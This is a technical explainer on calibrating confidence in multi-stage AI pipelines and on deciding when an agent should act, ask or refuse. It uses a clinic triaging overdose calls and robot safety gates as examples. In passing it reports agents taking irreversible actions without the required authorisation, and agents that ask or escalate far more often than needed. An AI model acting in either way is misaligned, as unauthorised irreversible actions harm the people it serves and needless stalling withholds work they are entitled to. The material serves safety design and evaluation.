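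PASC's coverage fell short of the 80% target. Kotte suggests that a single threshold works best for stricter targets, but the theorem guarantees coverage at every target if the cases are exchangeable, and these may not have been. For the name-finding stage alone, a 95% target gave 90.6% coverage on the actual split. When Kotte pooled the calibration and test sentences and divided them at random, coverage averaged 95.0%, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points. The test sentences therefore seem to have been harder than the calibration sentences.

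PASC's coverage was too high at the 90% target. Without ties, the theorem also limits average coverage to at most 90.1%. PASC got 96.4% for two different targets and the same result in all five repeats, which suggests that many sentences had nearly identical largest scores. The typing stage may be the reason, since its scores cluster around 0.01 and 0.77. As Timans and colleagues point out, taking the largest score works well only if the stages' scores are on comparable scales. Otherwise, a stage with high scores sets a threshold that is very lenient for the other stages. Replacing each score with its rank within its own stage avoids this.

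PASC's three-point lead over Bonferroni isn't good evidence that PASC is more efficient. Three methods with different coverage had the same set size, so set size barely responded to the thresholds. With 200 calibration sentences, the order reversed, with Bonferroni at 96.4% and PASC at 93.4%, though PASC's sets were smaller.

The benchmark also provides little evidence about how errors compound. On the actual split, the name-finding stage alone covered 86.0% at the 90% target, so nearly all the loss under independent calibration came from that stage. Three stages with independent errors, each with 90% coverage, would have covered 72.9% together.

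Kotte also divided the test sentences into fifths by their name-finding score. PASC covered 100% of the four easier fifths and 82% of the hardest, for an average of 96.4%. In the hardest fifth, Bonferroni covered 67% and independent calibration 30%. But failures were bound to concentrate there, because the same score determines both a sentence's fifth and whether its first stage counts as covered. Grouping by something other than the score, such as type of name, is more informative. PASC covered 97.3% of people's names and 91.2% of miscellaneous ones.

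### What PASC's coverage measures

The theorem in PASC assumes scores based on the true answer, but the experiment's formulas use the predicted answer, so the scores don't depend on whether the output was right. The name-finding score is one minus the probability of the label the model chose for the least certain word. The linking score is one minus the score of the top-ranked entry, and the typing score likewise uses the most probable type.

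Suppose the recogniser in the clinic transcribes "sixteen" as "six" with a confidence of 0.99. Kotte's formula gives a score of 0.01, so the call counts as covered, whereas a score based on the true count would be close to 1 and the call would count as a failure.

If the experiments used the scores as written, 96.4% is the share of sentences on which all three components were confident enough to pass. This acceptance rate doesn't show how accurate the accepted outputs were. According to an appendix, PASC calibrates the chance of meeting the chosen acceptance rule and "does not make an incorrect pipeline correct".

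When Kotte applied the thresholds from news text to Twitter posts and Wikipedia articles, PASC's coverage rose to 100%, while independent calibration fell to 64.8% and 59.0%. As acceptance rates, these figures mean that PASC accepted every output on text the pipeline wasn't calibrated for, while the independent thresholds held back more than a third. Kotte treats PASC's full coverage as robustness, but for a safety check, holding back doubtful cases would probably be better.

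The repair is simple if true labels are available. Ren and colleagues score each step by the confidence that the language model gave to the correct option. The resulting sets contain the correct option at every step in the chosen proportion of tasks. A person chooses whenever a set has more than one option, which turns this coverage into a guarantee of task success. A developer who adopts the largest-score method should check that the code uses the true label during calibration.

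### What the guaranteed percentage is a percentage of

Calibration can also control how often the system accepts a run that failed. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *ToolChain-CRC*, treat an agent's whole run as one case, from the request through retrieval and tool calls to the final answer. An auditor or a program labels each past run as a failure if any step failed, even when the final answer looks fine. The developer then chooses the highest risk score to accept, subject to

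$$\frac{1 + \text{number of accepted failures}}{n + 1} \le \text{target}$$

where $n$ is the number of labelled runs.

The test used a simple question-answering agent, with retrieval and tool use made harder after calibration. The target risk was 8%. Calibrating only the final answer gave a risk of 35.5%. Calibrating whole runs with a fixed rule gave 22.9%, which still missed the target because the new tasks no longer resembled those used for calibration. The full method gives more weight to similar past runs and becomes stricter when there are few of them. It reduced the risk to 5.5% by sending 86.4% of tasks for intervention.

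They define the risk as a share of all tasks, including those the agent didn't complete alone. It accepted 13.6 of every 100 tasks, and 5.5 of those failed, so about 40% of the accepted runs were failures. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the same distinction with a model that accepts 10 questions out of 100 and gets 2 of them wrong, so its error rate is 20% among accepted answers and 2% among all questions.

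A clinic also needs to know what share of overdoses the system misses. If overdoses are 1% of calls, a system that misses all of them still misses an overdose on only 1% of calls.

### Choosing a method by the data available

| Labelled data | Method | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Real inputs with correct final verdicts | Calibrate the final output directly | Finding and labelling enough hazards |
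| Separate data for each component | Error bound for numbers, Bonferroni with pooled sets for labels | Wider intervals or larger sets |
| None | No coverage guarantee is possible | Many false alarms from cautious rules |

With end-to-end labels, the clinic can calibrate the transfer decision itself. Suppose it has recordings of 99 past overdose calls and wants to transfer at least 95% of future ones to a nurse. It runs each recording through the complete pipeline and sorts the resulting hazard probabilities from lowest to highest. The conformal rule sets the transfer threshold at the fifth lowest. If future overdose calls are exchangeable with these 99, each has at least a 95% chance of being transferred.

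Calibrating the whole pipeline covers errors in the recogniser, the classifier and the check together, however they depend on each other. Overdose calls that never reached the check are included with a hazard probability of zero. If five or more of the 99 overdose calls are like this, the threshold is also zero and the clinic would have to transfer everyone, so it should fix the component that decides when the check runs. The 99 must also include some overdoses that the system missed at the time, so staff can't collect them only from calls that reached a nurse.

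If the clinic has only module-level data, it can use a recogniser set and a guard set, each with its own error budget, and transfer the call if any combination of their members indicates a hazard. It should calculate both thresholds from overdose calls, because the errors allowed across all calls could all fall on the dangerous ones. It also has to allow for cases where the true count isn't on the recogniser's list.

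Without labels, the recogniser's probabilities are only a rough guide, so the clinic can transfer every call with a count above 8 anywhere on the list and accept the false alarms while staff label recordings. A 95% target requires at least 19 labelled overdoses. With exactly 19, the threshold is the lowest hazard probability among them, and the true transfer rate has a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points around its average. With 99, the standard deviation is about 2 points. The clinic will need to update the threshold after release if its callers or recogniser change.

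## Deciding whether to act, ask or refuse

The clinic's check estimated a hazard probability of 0.21 for the caller who may have taken six, sixteen or sixty tablets. Whether that justifies a transfer depends on how bad each possible mistake would be.

Suppose a missed emergency costs 100, a needless transfer to a nurse costs 2 and a question to the caller costs 0.5, while a correct decision costs nothing. The units don't matter, because multiplying every cost by ten would leave every decision the same. If $p$ is the probability of a hazard, carrying on has an expected cost of $100p$ and transferring the call has an expected cost of $2(1-p)$. These are equal when

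$$p = \frac{2}{2 + 100} \approx 0.02$$

so an agent that can't ask questions should transfer any call with a hazard probability above about 2%. At 0.21, the options compare as follows:

| Decision | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Carry on | 0.21 × 100 = 21 |
| Transfer at once | 0.79 × 2 = 1.58 |
| Ask a question that settles the matter | 0.5 |

Asking is best here because it adds a loss of 0.5 and then lets the agent make the right choice. With these losses and perfect answers, asking is best at any hazard probability between 0.5% and 75%. Below that range the agent should carry on, and above it the agent should transfer the call without asking.

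Developers often settle doubtful cases with a blanket policy, either "block when unsure" or "allow when unsure". Both are special cases of the same calculation. If a miss does harm $M$ and a false alarm does harm $F$, the check should block when the probability of a real problem exceeds $F/(M+F)$. This threshold is close to zero when a miss is far worse, so the check should block on slight suspicion, and close to one when a false alarm is far worse. For a filter that hangs up on prank calls to an emergency line, the harm might be 100 for cutting off a real caller and 2 for letting a prank through. The filter should then hang up only when the probability of a prank is above 98%. When refusing or stopping is itself dangerous, the system needs a carefully chosen fallback.

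### When a question is worth its cost

The *value of information* is how much an answer is expected to reduce the loss from the decision that follows. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces the idea to work by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966. For the clinic's caller, the best decision without an answer has an expected loss of 1.58. A perfect answer reduces that to zero, so it is worth 1.58, compared with a loss of 0.5 from asking the question. A perfect answer is worth most, 1.96, when the hazard probability is exactly at the 2% threshold.

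An answer that can't change the decision has no value to the agent, however much it reduces uncertainty. Suppose the agent asks only how many tablets the caller took, and the caller clearly says "six". The hazard probability falls only to 0.02, because the tablets may be stronger than usual. The expected loss is now 2.00 for carrying on and 1.96 for transferring, so the agent should still transfer the call, just as it should after "sixteen" or "sixty". Asking has added 0.5 to the loss without changing the decision. A useful question would cover the strength of the tablets as well as the number. Lin and colleagues similarly argue that, for agents in general, the key question is whether intervening now would change the outcome.

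*CAPTURE* (2026) proves, for a simple yes-or-no case, that asking a question is worthwhile only if the current error rate exceeds the error rate of the answer plus the penalty for asking. This matters when a speech recogniser may mishear the reply.

In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested language model agents that weighed the expected gain from asking a user for missing details against the user's effort in answering. The tasks were a guessing game, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping. These agents matched or beat agents using the best hand-tuned confidence thresholds, by up to 1.36 points of utility when questions demanded a lot of effort.

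### Why one confidence cut-off does not fit every action

In 1970, C. K. Chow analysed when a recognition system should withhold its verdict. Under *Chow's reject rule*, the system gives its most probable answer only if that probability is above a cut-off, and the cut-off depends on the cost of an error relative to the cost of a rejection. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive a cut-off of the same form for language models that can pass a decision to a person:

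$$\text{act if confidence} \ge 1 - \frac{\text{cost of escalating}}{\text{cost of an error}}$$

For three things the clinic's agent might do, with 2 as the cost of escalating, this gives:

| Action | Cost of an error | Lowest confidence for acting |
|---|---|---|
| Give the opening hours | 1 | None |
| Book an appointment | 10 | 80% |
| Give dosage advice | 100 | 98% |

A single cut-off of 90% would be too strict for some actions and too lenient for others. An agent that was 85% sure of a booking would escalate it, although acting has an expected loss of 1.5 and escalating has a loss of 2. An agent that was 95% sure its dosage advice was safe would give the advice, although the expected loss from doing so is 5.

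A cut-off of 98% leaves little room for miscalibration. If the check reports a hazard probability of 1% when the true probability is 4%, that three-point error is enough to make the system miss a transfer it should have made. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that a constant bias in confidence shifts the effective cut-off by the same amount, so an overconfident system acts too often.

A developer could skip the arithmetic and let the language model choose. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on predictions about hotel bookings, loans, toxic comments and films. They told each model how accurate a simple predictor was on similar cases, and estimated the accuracy at which the model would escalate half the time. This cut-off ranged from 53% for GPT-5-mini to over 100% for Llama 3.3 70B, meaning that Llama's fitted escalation rate stayed above half even at perfect accuracy. Neither a model's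 size nor its family predicted its cut-off. A cut-off of 53% suits a task where an error is about twice as bad as an escalation, but for dosage advice an error is 50 times as bad.

Telling a model the costs helped mainly when it also reasoned before deciding. With an error four times as expensive as an escalation, the share of correct choices changed as follows:

| Model | No costs stated | Costs stated | Costs stated, with more reasoning |
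|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 62.0% | 63.9% | 78.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 64.7% | 75.8% | 87.1% |

### CATWAY's loss matrix

The alternative is to have the model estimate probabilities and let ordinary code apply the penalties. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) does this for robots that receive instructions in everyday language, using a *gate*, a check that runs before every robot action. Derner collected the model answers for its tests in November 2026.

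CATWAY sorts instructions into four conditions. A clear instruction is feasible and permitted, and has one reasonable reading. An ambiguous one, such as "put a bolt in tray 1" when there are three types of bolt, has several readings that lead to different actions. An infeasible one needs an object, place or ability that the robot lacks. An unsafe one breaks a safety rule or comes from someone without authority to give it.

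The gate can execute the instruction, ask about it or refuse it. A *loss matrix* gives the cost of each action under each condition:

| Action | Clear | Ambiguous | Infeasible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execute | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

These numbers are Derner's stated preferences, not measurements. Asking about an unsafe instruction has a penalty of 2 because a person who insists may get the robot to carry it out. Asking about an ambiguous instruction has no penalty because it is the right response, whereas the clinic assigns a penalty of 0.5 to every question.

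Write $c$, $a$, $i$ and $u$ for the probabilities of clear, ambiguous, infeasible and unsafe. Multiplying each row by these probabilities gives the expected losses:

$$\text{execute} = 5a + 3i + 20u \qquad \text{ask} = c + i + 2u \qquad \text{refuse} = 4c + 3a$$

Executing is cheapest when

$$c > 5a + 2i + 18u$$

and refusing is cheapest when $4i + 5u > 3$. In all other cases the gate asks. The weight of 18 on $u$ is the difference between executing an unsafe instruction (20) and asking about it (2).

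If only one condition other than clear is possible, these inequalities become simple thresholds:

| Alternative to clear | Execute if $c$ is above | Refuse if $c$ is below |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 5/6 (83%) | Never |
| Infeasible | 2/3 (67%) | 1/4 (25%) |
| Unsafe | 18/19 (95%) | 2/5 (40%) |

With all four conditions in play, a small change can alter the decision. The first two rows below differ by one percentage point, moved from clear to unsafe:

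| Clear, ambiguous, infeasible, unsafe | Execute | Ask | Refuse | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.04, 0.03, 0.03 | 0.89 | 0.99 | 3.72 | Execute |
| 0.89, 0.04, 0.03, 0.04 | 1.09 | 1.00 | 3.68 | Ask |
| 0.85, 0.05, 0.10, 0 | 0.55 | 0.95 | 3.55 | Execute |
| 0.94, 0, 0, 0.06 | 1.20 | 1.06 | 3.76 | Ask |

The last two rows give another reason not to use a single cut-off. The gate executes an instruction that is 85% likely to be clear but asks about one that is 94% likely to be clear, because the remaining 6% is the probability that the instruction is dangerous.

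The bottom row could describe the warehouse robot. Suppose its detector gives a probability of 0.94 to "box" and 0.06 to "crouching worker", and an order to drive down the aisle is clear if the object is a box and unsafe if it is a worker. As with the clinic's readings, a developer can run the gate once for each label and average the resulting probabilities, weighted by the detector's probability for each label. This averaging is valid because the expected losses are linear in the probabilities.

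### How CATWAY performed

CATWAY uses a logistic regression to estimate four probabilities from eleven model outputs. In ten of the outputs the model names the condition, and in the other it scores the instruction for ambiguity, infeasibility and risk. If the gate asks a question, it adds the person's reply to the instruction, estimates the probabilities again and chooses between executing and refusing.

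Derner fitted the regression on 432 labelled household instructions and then tested it unchanged on 441 other household instructions, 181 for a factory arm and a delivery robot, and 198 from TRUST-NAV, a smart-home benchmark by other researchers. The tests used small versions of Claude, GPT-6 and Gemma 4, each with and without a reasoning step. Mean losses per instruction, averaged over these six configurations, were:

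| Method | Outputs per decision | Household | New robots | TRUST-NAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CATWAY | 11 | 0.28 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Ten votes with the loss matrix | 10 | 0.37 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| Conformal set from ten votes | 10 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Prompt that states the costs | 1 | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Agent with no gate | 1 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Prompt that asks for a decision | 1 | 0.83 | 0.31 | 0.40 |

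Derner compared CATWAY with the last three methods in each configuration, for a total of 18 comparisons per test set. CATWAY's cost was significantly lower in all 18 household comparisons, 9 of those for the new robots and 10 of those on TRUST-NAV, and was never significantly higher. But unlike CATWAY, those three methods had no labelled examples to learn from. Outside the household tests, CATWAY did no better than the conformal sets, which used the same labelled data.

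CATWAY executed none of the 142 unsafe instructions in any configuration. This is weak evidence that it is safer than the alternatives, because the conformal sets and the voting gate also executed none, and the prompt that stated the costs executed only five in 852 attempts. Although CATWAY had lower losses, it executed 72% of the clear instructions on the household tests, while the prompt that simply asked for a decision executed 92%.

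The tests covered decisions about text, without any real or simulated robot movement, and used scripted replies instead of people's answers. The models received a written description of each scene rather than camera images, so the results leave out the errors a real detector would make.

### When every vote agrees

The voting gate in the second row of the table failed badly in two of the six configurations, where it never executed a single clear instruction. The cause was a small constant in the way it turned votes into probabilities. With ten votes, it estimated the probability of a condition as

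$$\frac{\text{votes for the condition} + \nu}{10 + 4\nu}$$

where $\nu$ (nu) is a number fitted to the calibration data. It keeps some probability for conditions that got no votes. If all ten votes are for "clear", the execution rule becomes $10 + \nu > 25\nu$, so the gate executes only if $\nu$ is below 5/12, or about 0.417.

The votes were unanimous on 74% to 98% of the calibration instructions, depending on the configuration. Whenever they were unanimous for "clear", this one comparison decided whether the gate executed the instruction or asked about it. For Gemma 4 without reasoning, the fitted $\nu$ was 0.447, which gave a unanimous vote for "clear" a probability of 88.6%, so the gate asked a question. At 0.398, the next lower value Derner tried, the probability would have been 89.7% and the gate would have executed the instruction.

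This caution was reasonable for household instructions, where 38 of Gemma's 199 unanimous "clear" votes were wrong by the benchmark's labels. For the new robots, all 42 unanimous "clear" votes were right, so every question was unnecessary. The gate's mean loss there was 0.271, compared with 0.094 for asking Gemma directly for a decision. With the lower $\nu$, the gate's loss would have been 0.039. The graded scores in CATWAY prevent this all-or-nothing behaviour because they can vary even when every vote agrees. A team that relies on agreement between repeated samples should check how often its samples are unanimous.

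### KnowNo asks when several actions remain

In KnowNo, the earlier method by Ren and colleagues, a language model proposes four possible next steps for a robot, and the program adds "an option not listed here". The robot asks a person to choose whenever the conformal set holds more than one of these options, and this rule doesn't use costs. For example, if a robot is told to put "the bowl" in the microwave, its set might include one option for a plastic bowl and another for a metal bowl, so it would ask which to use.

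Because the sets contain actions rather than readings, the system avoids some unnecessary questions. If the clinic's possible readings are "sixteen" and "sixty", and both lead to a transfer, the set contains only that action and the system doesn't need to ask which number was meant.

However, KnowNo applies one success rate to every task. The robot asks about a choice between two soft drinks just as it does about a choice between two bowls, although the wrong bowl could start a fire. KnowNo can also drop an unlikely but serious alternative from the set. With the clinic's earlier cut-off of 0.14, it would drop "sixteen" at a probability of 5%, which is well above the 2% transfer threshold.

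A robot may also have to ask many questions to meet its target success rate. In a test where a robot arm sorted toy food by a person's preferences, the target was 75%. The robot succeeded in 74% of trials with help and 38% without, but it asked for help in 92% of trials. Ren and colleagues' guarantee also assumes that people answer accurately and that the text given to the language model describes the objects correctly, so it does not cover an object detector's mistakes.

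### When tool-using agents should step back

Agents that use software tools face the same choice at every step. In *Agents' Last Doubt*, Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026) measured what would have happened if an agent had chosen differently. They saved 378 simulated tasks at 1,036 points and tried every available type of action from each point: asking the user, searching, making a reversible change or making an irreversible one. They then trained a controller, SURE-Act, to override the agent's choice. For each type of action, it predicts success, interaction cost and critical errors, which are irreversible actions taken without the required authorisation.

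Always asking ranked 17th of 18 ways to choose the next action, ahead only of always making an irreversible change. Overriding the agent too often also did harm. When the SURE-Act controller intervened at 93% of decision points, the agent's task score fell by 0.071. With a rule that returned control to the agent once the controller had made the same choice three times in a row, SURE-Act intervened at 23% of decision points and the score rose by 0.034.

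But critical errors became more common with this improved version in every test where Liu and colleagues report them. They therefore describe the improvement as a gain in competence, not safety. A developer who tracks only a combined score for success and safety could easily miss such a change, so critical errors should be reported separately.

Training an agent to choose between acting, asking and refusing can make its confidence less reliable for safety checks. Zhou, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small Qwen3 model to choose between answering, calling a tool, asking and reporting that it couldn't help. Its accuracy rose from 69% to 72%, but the share of its wrong decisions made with low uncertainty rose from 34.5% to 70.2%. Rewarding the model for being less certain when wrong raised accuracy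 to 81% and separated right decisions from wrong ones more clearly. After any such training, a team should recalibrate the check before using its old thresholds.

### When people ask for clarification

People also weigh their uncertainty against the consequences of acting, but they don't strike the balance that a safety check needs. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) asked 125 people to choose replies in everyday scenes, such as a bartender hearing "What drinks do you have?" When the bar had many drinks, participants were more likely to ask what the customer wanted if they had no idea of the customer's taste. When it had few, they tended to list them all, and uncertainty made no clear difference to how often they asked.

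In another experiment, 120 people judged scenes in which getting an instruction wrong would do little harm, such as opening the wrong kitchen cabinet, or a lot, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer. They rated how likely they were to ask a question on a scale from 0 to 100. Going from no uncertainty to a little raised the rating by about 20 points, and further uncertainty had no clear effect. The estimated effect of more harmful mistakes was only 4.5 points.

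Tsvilodub and colleagues explain the answers in the bar scenes with *expected regret*, which is how much a person expects to lose by acting now instead of with full information. It equals the value of perfect information, which is 1.58 for the clinic's caller. A model based on expected regret fitted the data better than versions that ignored uncertainty or cost. Still, cost had only a small effect in the sledgehammer experiment, and the clinic's costs differ by a factor of 50, which is a reason not to copy people's habits directly.

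### If the costs are guesses

A team that chooses a confidence cut-off implicitly decides how many needless transfers are as bad as one missed overdose, although nobody can measure that number exactly. Under Chow's rule, a cut-off of 90% is right only if an error is ten times as bad as an escalation. If the team writes this ratio down, nurses and managers can dispute it.

The team can then check whether the uncertainty about costs matters. For the caller with a hazard probability of 0.21, very different guesses lead to the same decision:

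| Cost of a miss | Cost of a needless transfer | Carry on | Transfer | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 4.20 | 3.95 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 2 | 21.00 | 1.58 | 0.50 |
| 500 | 1 | 105.00 | 0.79 | 0.50 |

If a caller's hazard probability is 0.01, the agent should carry on when the penalty for a miss is 20 and ask when it is 100. The clinic can rerun past calls with several sets of penalties to find the calls where the decision changes, then have staff discuss them.

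Derner tested CATWAY with ten other loss matrices. For the new robots, its mean loss stayed between 0.05 and 0.09 as the loss assigned to executing an unsafe instruction varied from 5 to 100. In the household and new-robot tests, CATWAY had a lower loss than the three simple methods in at least 15 of 18 comparisons under every matrix. The result was less stable on TRUST-NAV, where CATWAY had a lower loss in only 8 of 18 comparisons when the loss for asking a question was halved. Derner didn't put the new values into the prompt that stated the losses and rerun it, which favours CATWAY.

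### If questions tire users

The burden of a question depends on when it comes and how many came before it. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* cites earlier experiments in which the timing of an interruption affected how well people did a task, and people needed time to recover from badly timed ones. The clinic's penalty of 0.5 for asking a question may therefore be too low for a caller who has already answered three.

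One remedy is a question budget. Suppose the clinic decides that the agent may ask a safety question on at most one call in ten. Staff can raise the price of a question in the calculation until past calls meet that limit:

| Price of a question | Carry on below | Ask between | Transfer above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5% | 0.5% and 75% | 75% |
| 1.0 | 1% | 1% and 50% | 50% |
| 1.5 | 1.5% | 1.5% and 25% | 25% |
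| 2.0 | 2% | Never | 2% |

As the penalty for asking rises, the agent drops the least valuable questions first. It would still ask the caller at 0.21 a question if the penalty were 1.5. At 2.0 it never asks, because even a perfect answer is worth at most 1.96.

The person who answers may also be serving several agents at once. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, modelled agents that can search records for a missing detail, ask a shared human, or do work that doesn't depend on the answer. They assign separate penalties to interrupting the person and to the time spent answering, and an agent can withdraw a question if it finds the answer first. They prove that no ranking based on each agent's situation alone is always optimal, because each question delays the others. Their method estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases, it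 reduced the total penalty by 18% to 31% on average compared with three standard rules for when to ask. The model assumes that every answer is correct.

The clinic's nurses are a shared resource too. If they are so busy that the penalty for a needless transfer rises from 2 to 10, the transfer threshold rises from 2% to 10/110, or about 9%. Calls with an emergency probability between 2% and 9% then continue without a nurse unless the agent asks a question, so a staff shortage leads to more missed emergencies.

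An agent with a limited number of questions also needs a rule for when they run out. It must then either carry on or transfer the caller, and with the original losses the threshold for transferring is again 2%. The caller at 21% should therefore go to a nurse, with an expected loss of 1.58. A program that carries on by default would raise the expected loss to 21.

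## Confirming with the user and adding a second source of evidence

Asking the clinic's caller a question looked cheap because the calculation assumed a perfect answer. In practice the reply comes down the same phone line to the same recogniser that caused the doubt. Suppose the recogniser gets the reply wrong 5% of the time, turning dangerous answers into safe ones as often as the reverse. At a hazard probability of 0.21, the expected cost of asking is then

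$$0.5 + 0.21 \times 0.05 \times 100 + 0.79 \times 0.05 \times 2 = 1.63$$

Transferring the caller at once has a loss of 1.58, so the agent should now skip the question. Asking and transferring at once break even at an error rate of about 4.8%. Above 7%, even a reassuring reply leaves the hazard probability over the 2% transfer threshold, so the agent would transfer the caller whatever answer the recogniser returned.

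Asking the user is still useful for lower-risk calls, even when some answers are wrong. If 5% of answers are wrong, asking is the best choice when the probability of a hazard is between about 0.6% and 20%, compared with 0.5% to 75% when answers are always correct.

Nearly all the extra loss (1.05 out of 1.13) comes from dangerous answers that the recogniser misclassifies as safe. If the clinic cuts that error to 1% and leaves the opposite error at 5%, the total loss from asking falls to 0.79. An agent can reduce this error by treating any unclear reply as dangerous.

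The error rate has to come from the calls in which the agent would ask. Those calls are more likely to involve bad lines or accents that the recogniser handles badly, so the average error rate over all calls will probably be too low.

### Why a bare "yes" is weak evidence

The usual way to confirm a value is to read it back: "You took six tablets, is that right?" Suppose 98% of callers who took six say "yes", but so do 20% of those who took some other number, because they are distracted or because "six" sounds like "sixteen" to them too. Before the question, the chance that "six" was wrong was 20%. After a "yes", it is

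$$\frac{0.20 \times 0.20}{0.20 \times 0.20 + 0.80 \times 0.98} = 0.049$$

or about 5%. Now suppose the agent asks "How many tablets was that?" without suggesting a number, and the recogniser outputs "six" for 95% of callers who took six and 5% of the others. After a second "six", the chance of a wrong count is 1.3%.

These percentages are invented, but the reason for the gap applies generally. A reply is strong evidence for "six" only if callers who took a different number would rarely give it. People say "yes" for many reasons, while a caller who took sixteen has little reason to say "six". If the agent misheard, a restated number also corrects the mistake, whereas "no" leaves the agent without a number.

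Hospital staff use a similar routine called closed-loop communication, in which the person who receives an order repeats it and the person who gave it confirms. *Completeness and Audibility of Verbal Orders for Medications and Blood Products* reports that trauma teams did this for 111 of 151 spoken medication orders. The study came after an incident in which an incomplete spoken order led to a patient with O-negative blood receiving O-positive. Repeating an order doesn't supply missing details, just as reading back "six tablets" won't reveal how strong they were.

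Confirmation also takes time, and agents often do it badly. In tests by Ray and Barres, agents checked more carefully when a value was hard or unfamiliar, but not when the caller had the voice they handled worst. When they checked a wrong value with the caller, they corrected it only 24 to 37% of the time. A fixed procedure of spelling, read-back, correction and confirmation raised the share of tasks that succeeded under all three test conditions by 14 to 31 percentage points, but added 21 to 28 seconds to each call.

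The extra time is easier to justify for some actions than for others. When Bogavelli and colleagues assess an agent, they expect it to clarify doubtful values before it changes a record or does anything irreversible. For simple lookups, they expect it to ask only if the lookup fails.

### Matching the question to the cause

The caller can repeat a word that a passing lorry drowned out, but if the name of a medicine isn't in the recogniser's vocabulary, a clear repetition will probably fail too, and it is better to ask the caller to spell it. However, when Ray and colleagues instructed their agents to have callers spell names letter by letter, authentication still often failed.

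In *Proactive for Uncertainty*, Peng, Ma and colleagues (2026) built small detectors that use a speech recogniser's internal state to try to identify the cause of possible errors. One looks for words damaged by noise. Another looks for clearly recorded words that the recogniser still gets wrong, such as rare names. A third looks for speech for which the recogniser produced no text, which ordinary confidence scores can't flag.

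On recordings of financial calls, the detector for clearly recorded words found 58% of the wrong ones, and an entropy-based score found 24%. Both flagged 4% of the correct words. On accented speech, the detector found 39% and the entropy-based score found 13%. The detector for missing speech found about 45% of dropped words in distorted recordings.

A language model then used these diagnoses to ask up to three rounds of questions:

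| Recordings | Word error rate before | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Financial calls with added noise | 17.6% | 12.1% |
| Indian-accented speech, replies in a clear standard voice | 6.1% | 4.7% |
| Indian-accented speech, replies in the original accent | 6.1% | 5.2% |

A language model, rather than real people, wrote the replies to the questions, and a speech synthesiser read them aloud. When the synthesiser kept the speaker's accent, about a third of the improvement disappeared, because the accent caused the same recognition problems in the reply as in the original sentence. On clean, read-aloud speech, the questions helped no more than giving a language model the recogniser's alternative transcripts and letting it choose. A clinic with mostly clear lines might therefore get much of the benefit without asking any questions.

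### PARDON asks for one stretch again

*Ask, Don't Guess* (Parashar, Jyothi and Sarawagi, October 2026) describes PARDON, which predicts where a repetition would improve the transcript, rather than where the transcript is wrong. The two can differ because a recogniser that confuses two words with the same sound will confuse them again, so interrupting the speaker would not help.

PARDON's training data came from meetings and dinner parties recorded with a distant microphone and a close one for each speaker. The researchers ran one recogniser on both recordings and marked the places where the distant transcript differed from the close one. A small network learned to predict these places from the distant recording alone, while the person was still talking. PARDON groups words flagged as likely errors into a span, and interrupts when the expected reduction in errors outweighs the burden of interrupting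 the speaker and having the words repeated.

The request quotes the words on either side of the span. For "I took six tablets", PARDON would prompt the caller for what they said between "I took" and "tablets", which avoids suggesting a number. If the caller's whole answer was one short phrase, there are no surrounding words to quote, so PARDON uses the weaker "Did you say…?" instead. A caller who answers "how many?" with just "sixteen" could get this question.

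Parashar and colleagues compared PARDON with five other ways to find errors. They set each method so that 70% of the tokens it flagged were errors that the close recording corrected, then measured what share of those errors it found:

| Recordings | PARDON | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| AMI meetings | 32.5% | 25.3% |
| NOTSOFAR-1 meetings | 39.4% | 25.9% |
| CHiME-6 dinner parties | 49.4% | 44.4% |
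| DiPCo dinner parties | 10.0% | 11.0% |

The headline result, that PARDON finds up to 52% more wrong tokens, comes from the second row. On DiPCo, which had only 0.7 hours of training speech, plain entropy did slightly better than PARDON. A version trained on the much larger CHiME-6 found 24.4% of DiPCo's errors. Even in the best row, PARDON missed half of the errors, so a safety check can't treat an unflagged number as confirmed.

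Repetition reduced word error rate by up to 24% in relative terms. On the AMI meetings, a 23% reduction required roughly five interruptions per minute of speech, which few callers would accept. A clinic could interrupt less often by asking callers to repeat only tablet counts, strengths and the word "not". The replies were also easier to transcribe than a real caller's would be, since they were either synthetic speech or excerpts from the close microphone. With the excerpts, the reduction on AMI was 16%.

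### Needless questions can introduce errors

PARDON passes the transcribed reply to a language model, which rewrites only the doubtful span. In one published example, the recogniser had correctly transcribed a second "menu" in a rambling sentence about right-clicking. PARDON asked the speaker about it anyway, and the reply was transcribed as "Menu." The language model then deleted the word. In another example, the speaker had said "there something like that", and after an unnecessary question the model changed "there" to "there's".

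Neither change matters much, but a third example is more worrying for a clinic. The first transcript had dropped several words, including "seven". The repetition recovered them, but the language model removed them again. The recogniser can also get the reply wrong, as it did when it transcribed "For I yeah the whistle" as "For hell yeah, the whistle".

The component that merges the reply into the transcript can also pass a wrong value to the check. The clinic's agent should therefore keep the original readings and the reply as separate evidence and give the check both. If the first answer was probably "six" and the second was probably "sixteen", a rewritten transcript would hide the disagreement, which is a good reason to call a nurse.

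### What a different channel changes

A second spoken answer is subject to the same line noise and accent as the first, but a keypad avoids both. If callers mistype 1% of the time, in either direction, asking them to enter the number gives a total loss of 0.73, or 1.23 if typing is twice as much trouble as speaking. Both are below the 1.58 for an immediate transfer.

| New evidence | What it avoids | What can still go wrong |
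|---|---|---|
| "Six tablets, is that right?" | Little | The caller agrees without listening |
| "How many was that?" | Brief noises | The same accent or bad line causes the same error |
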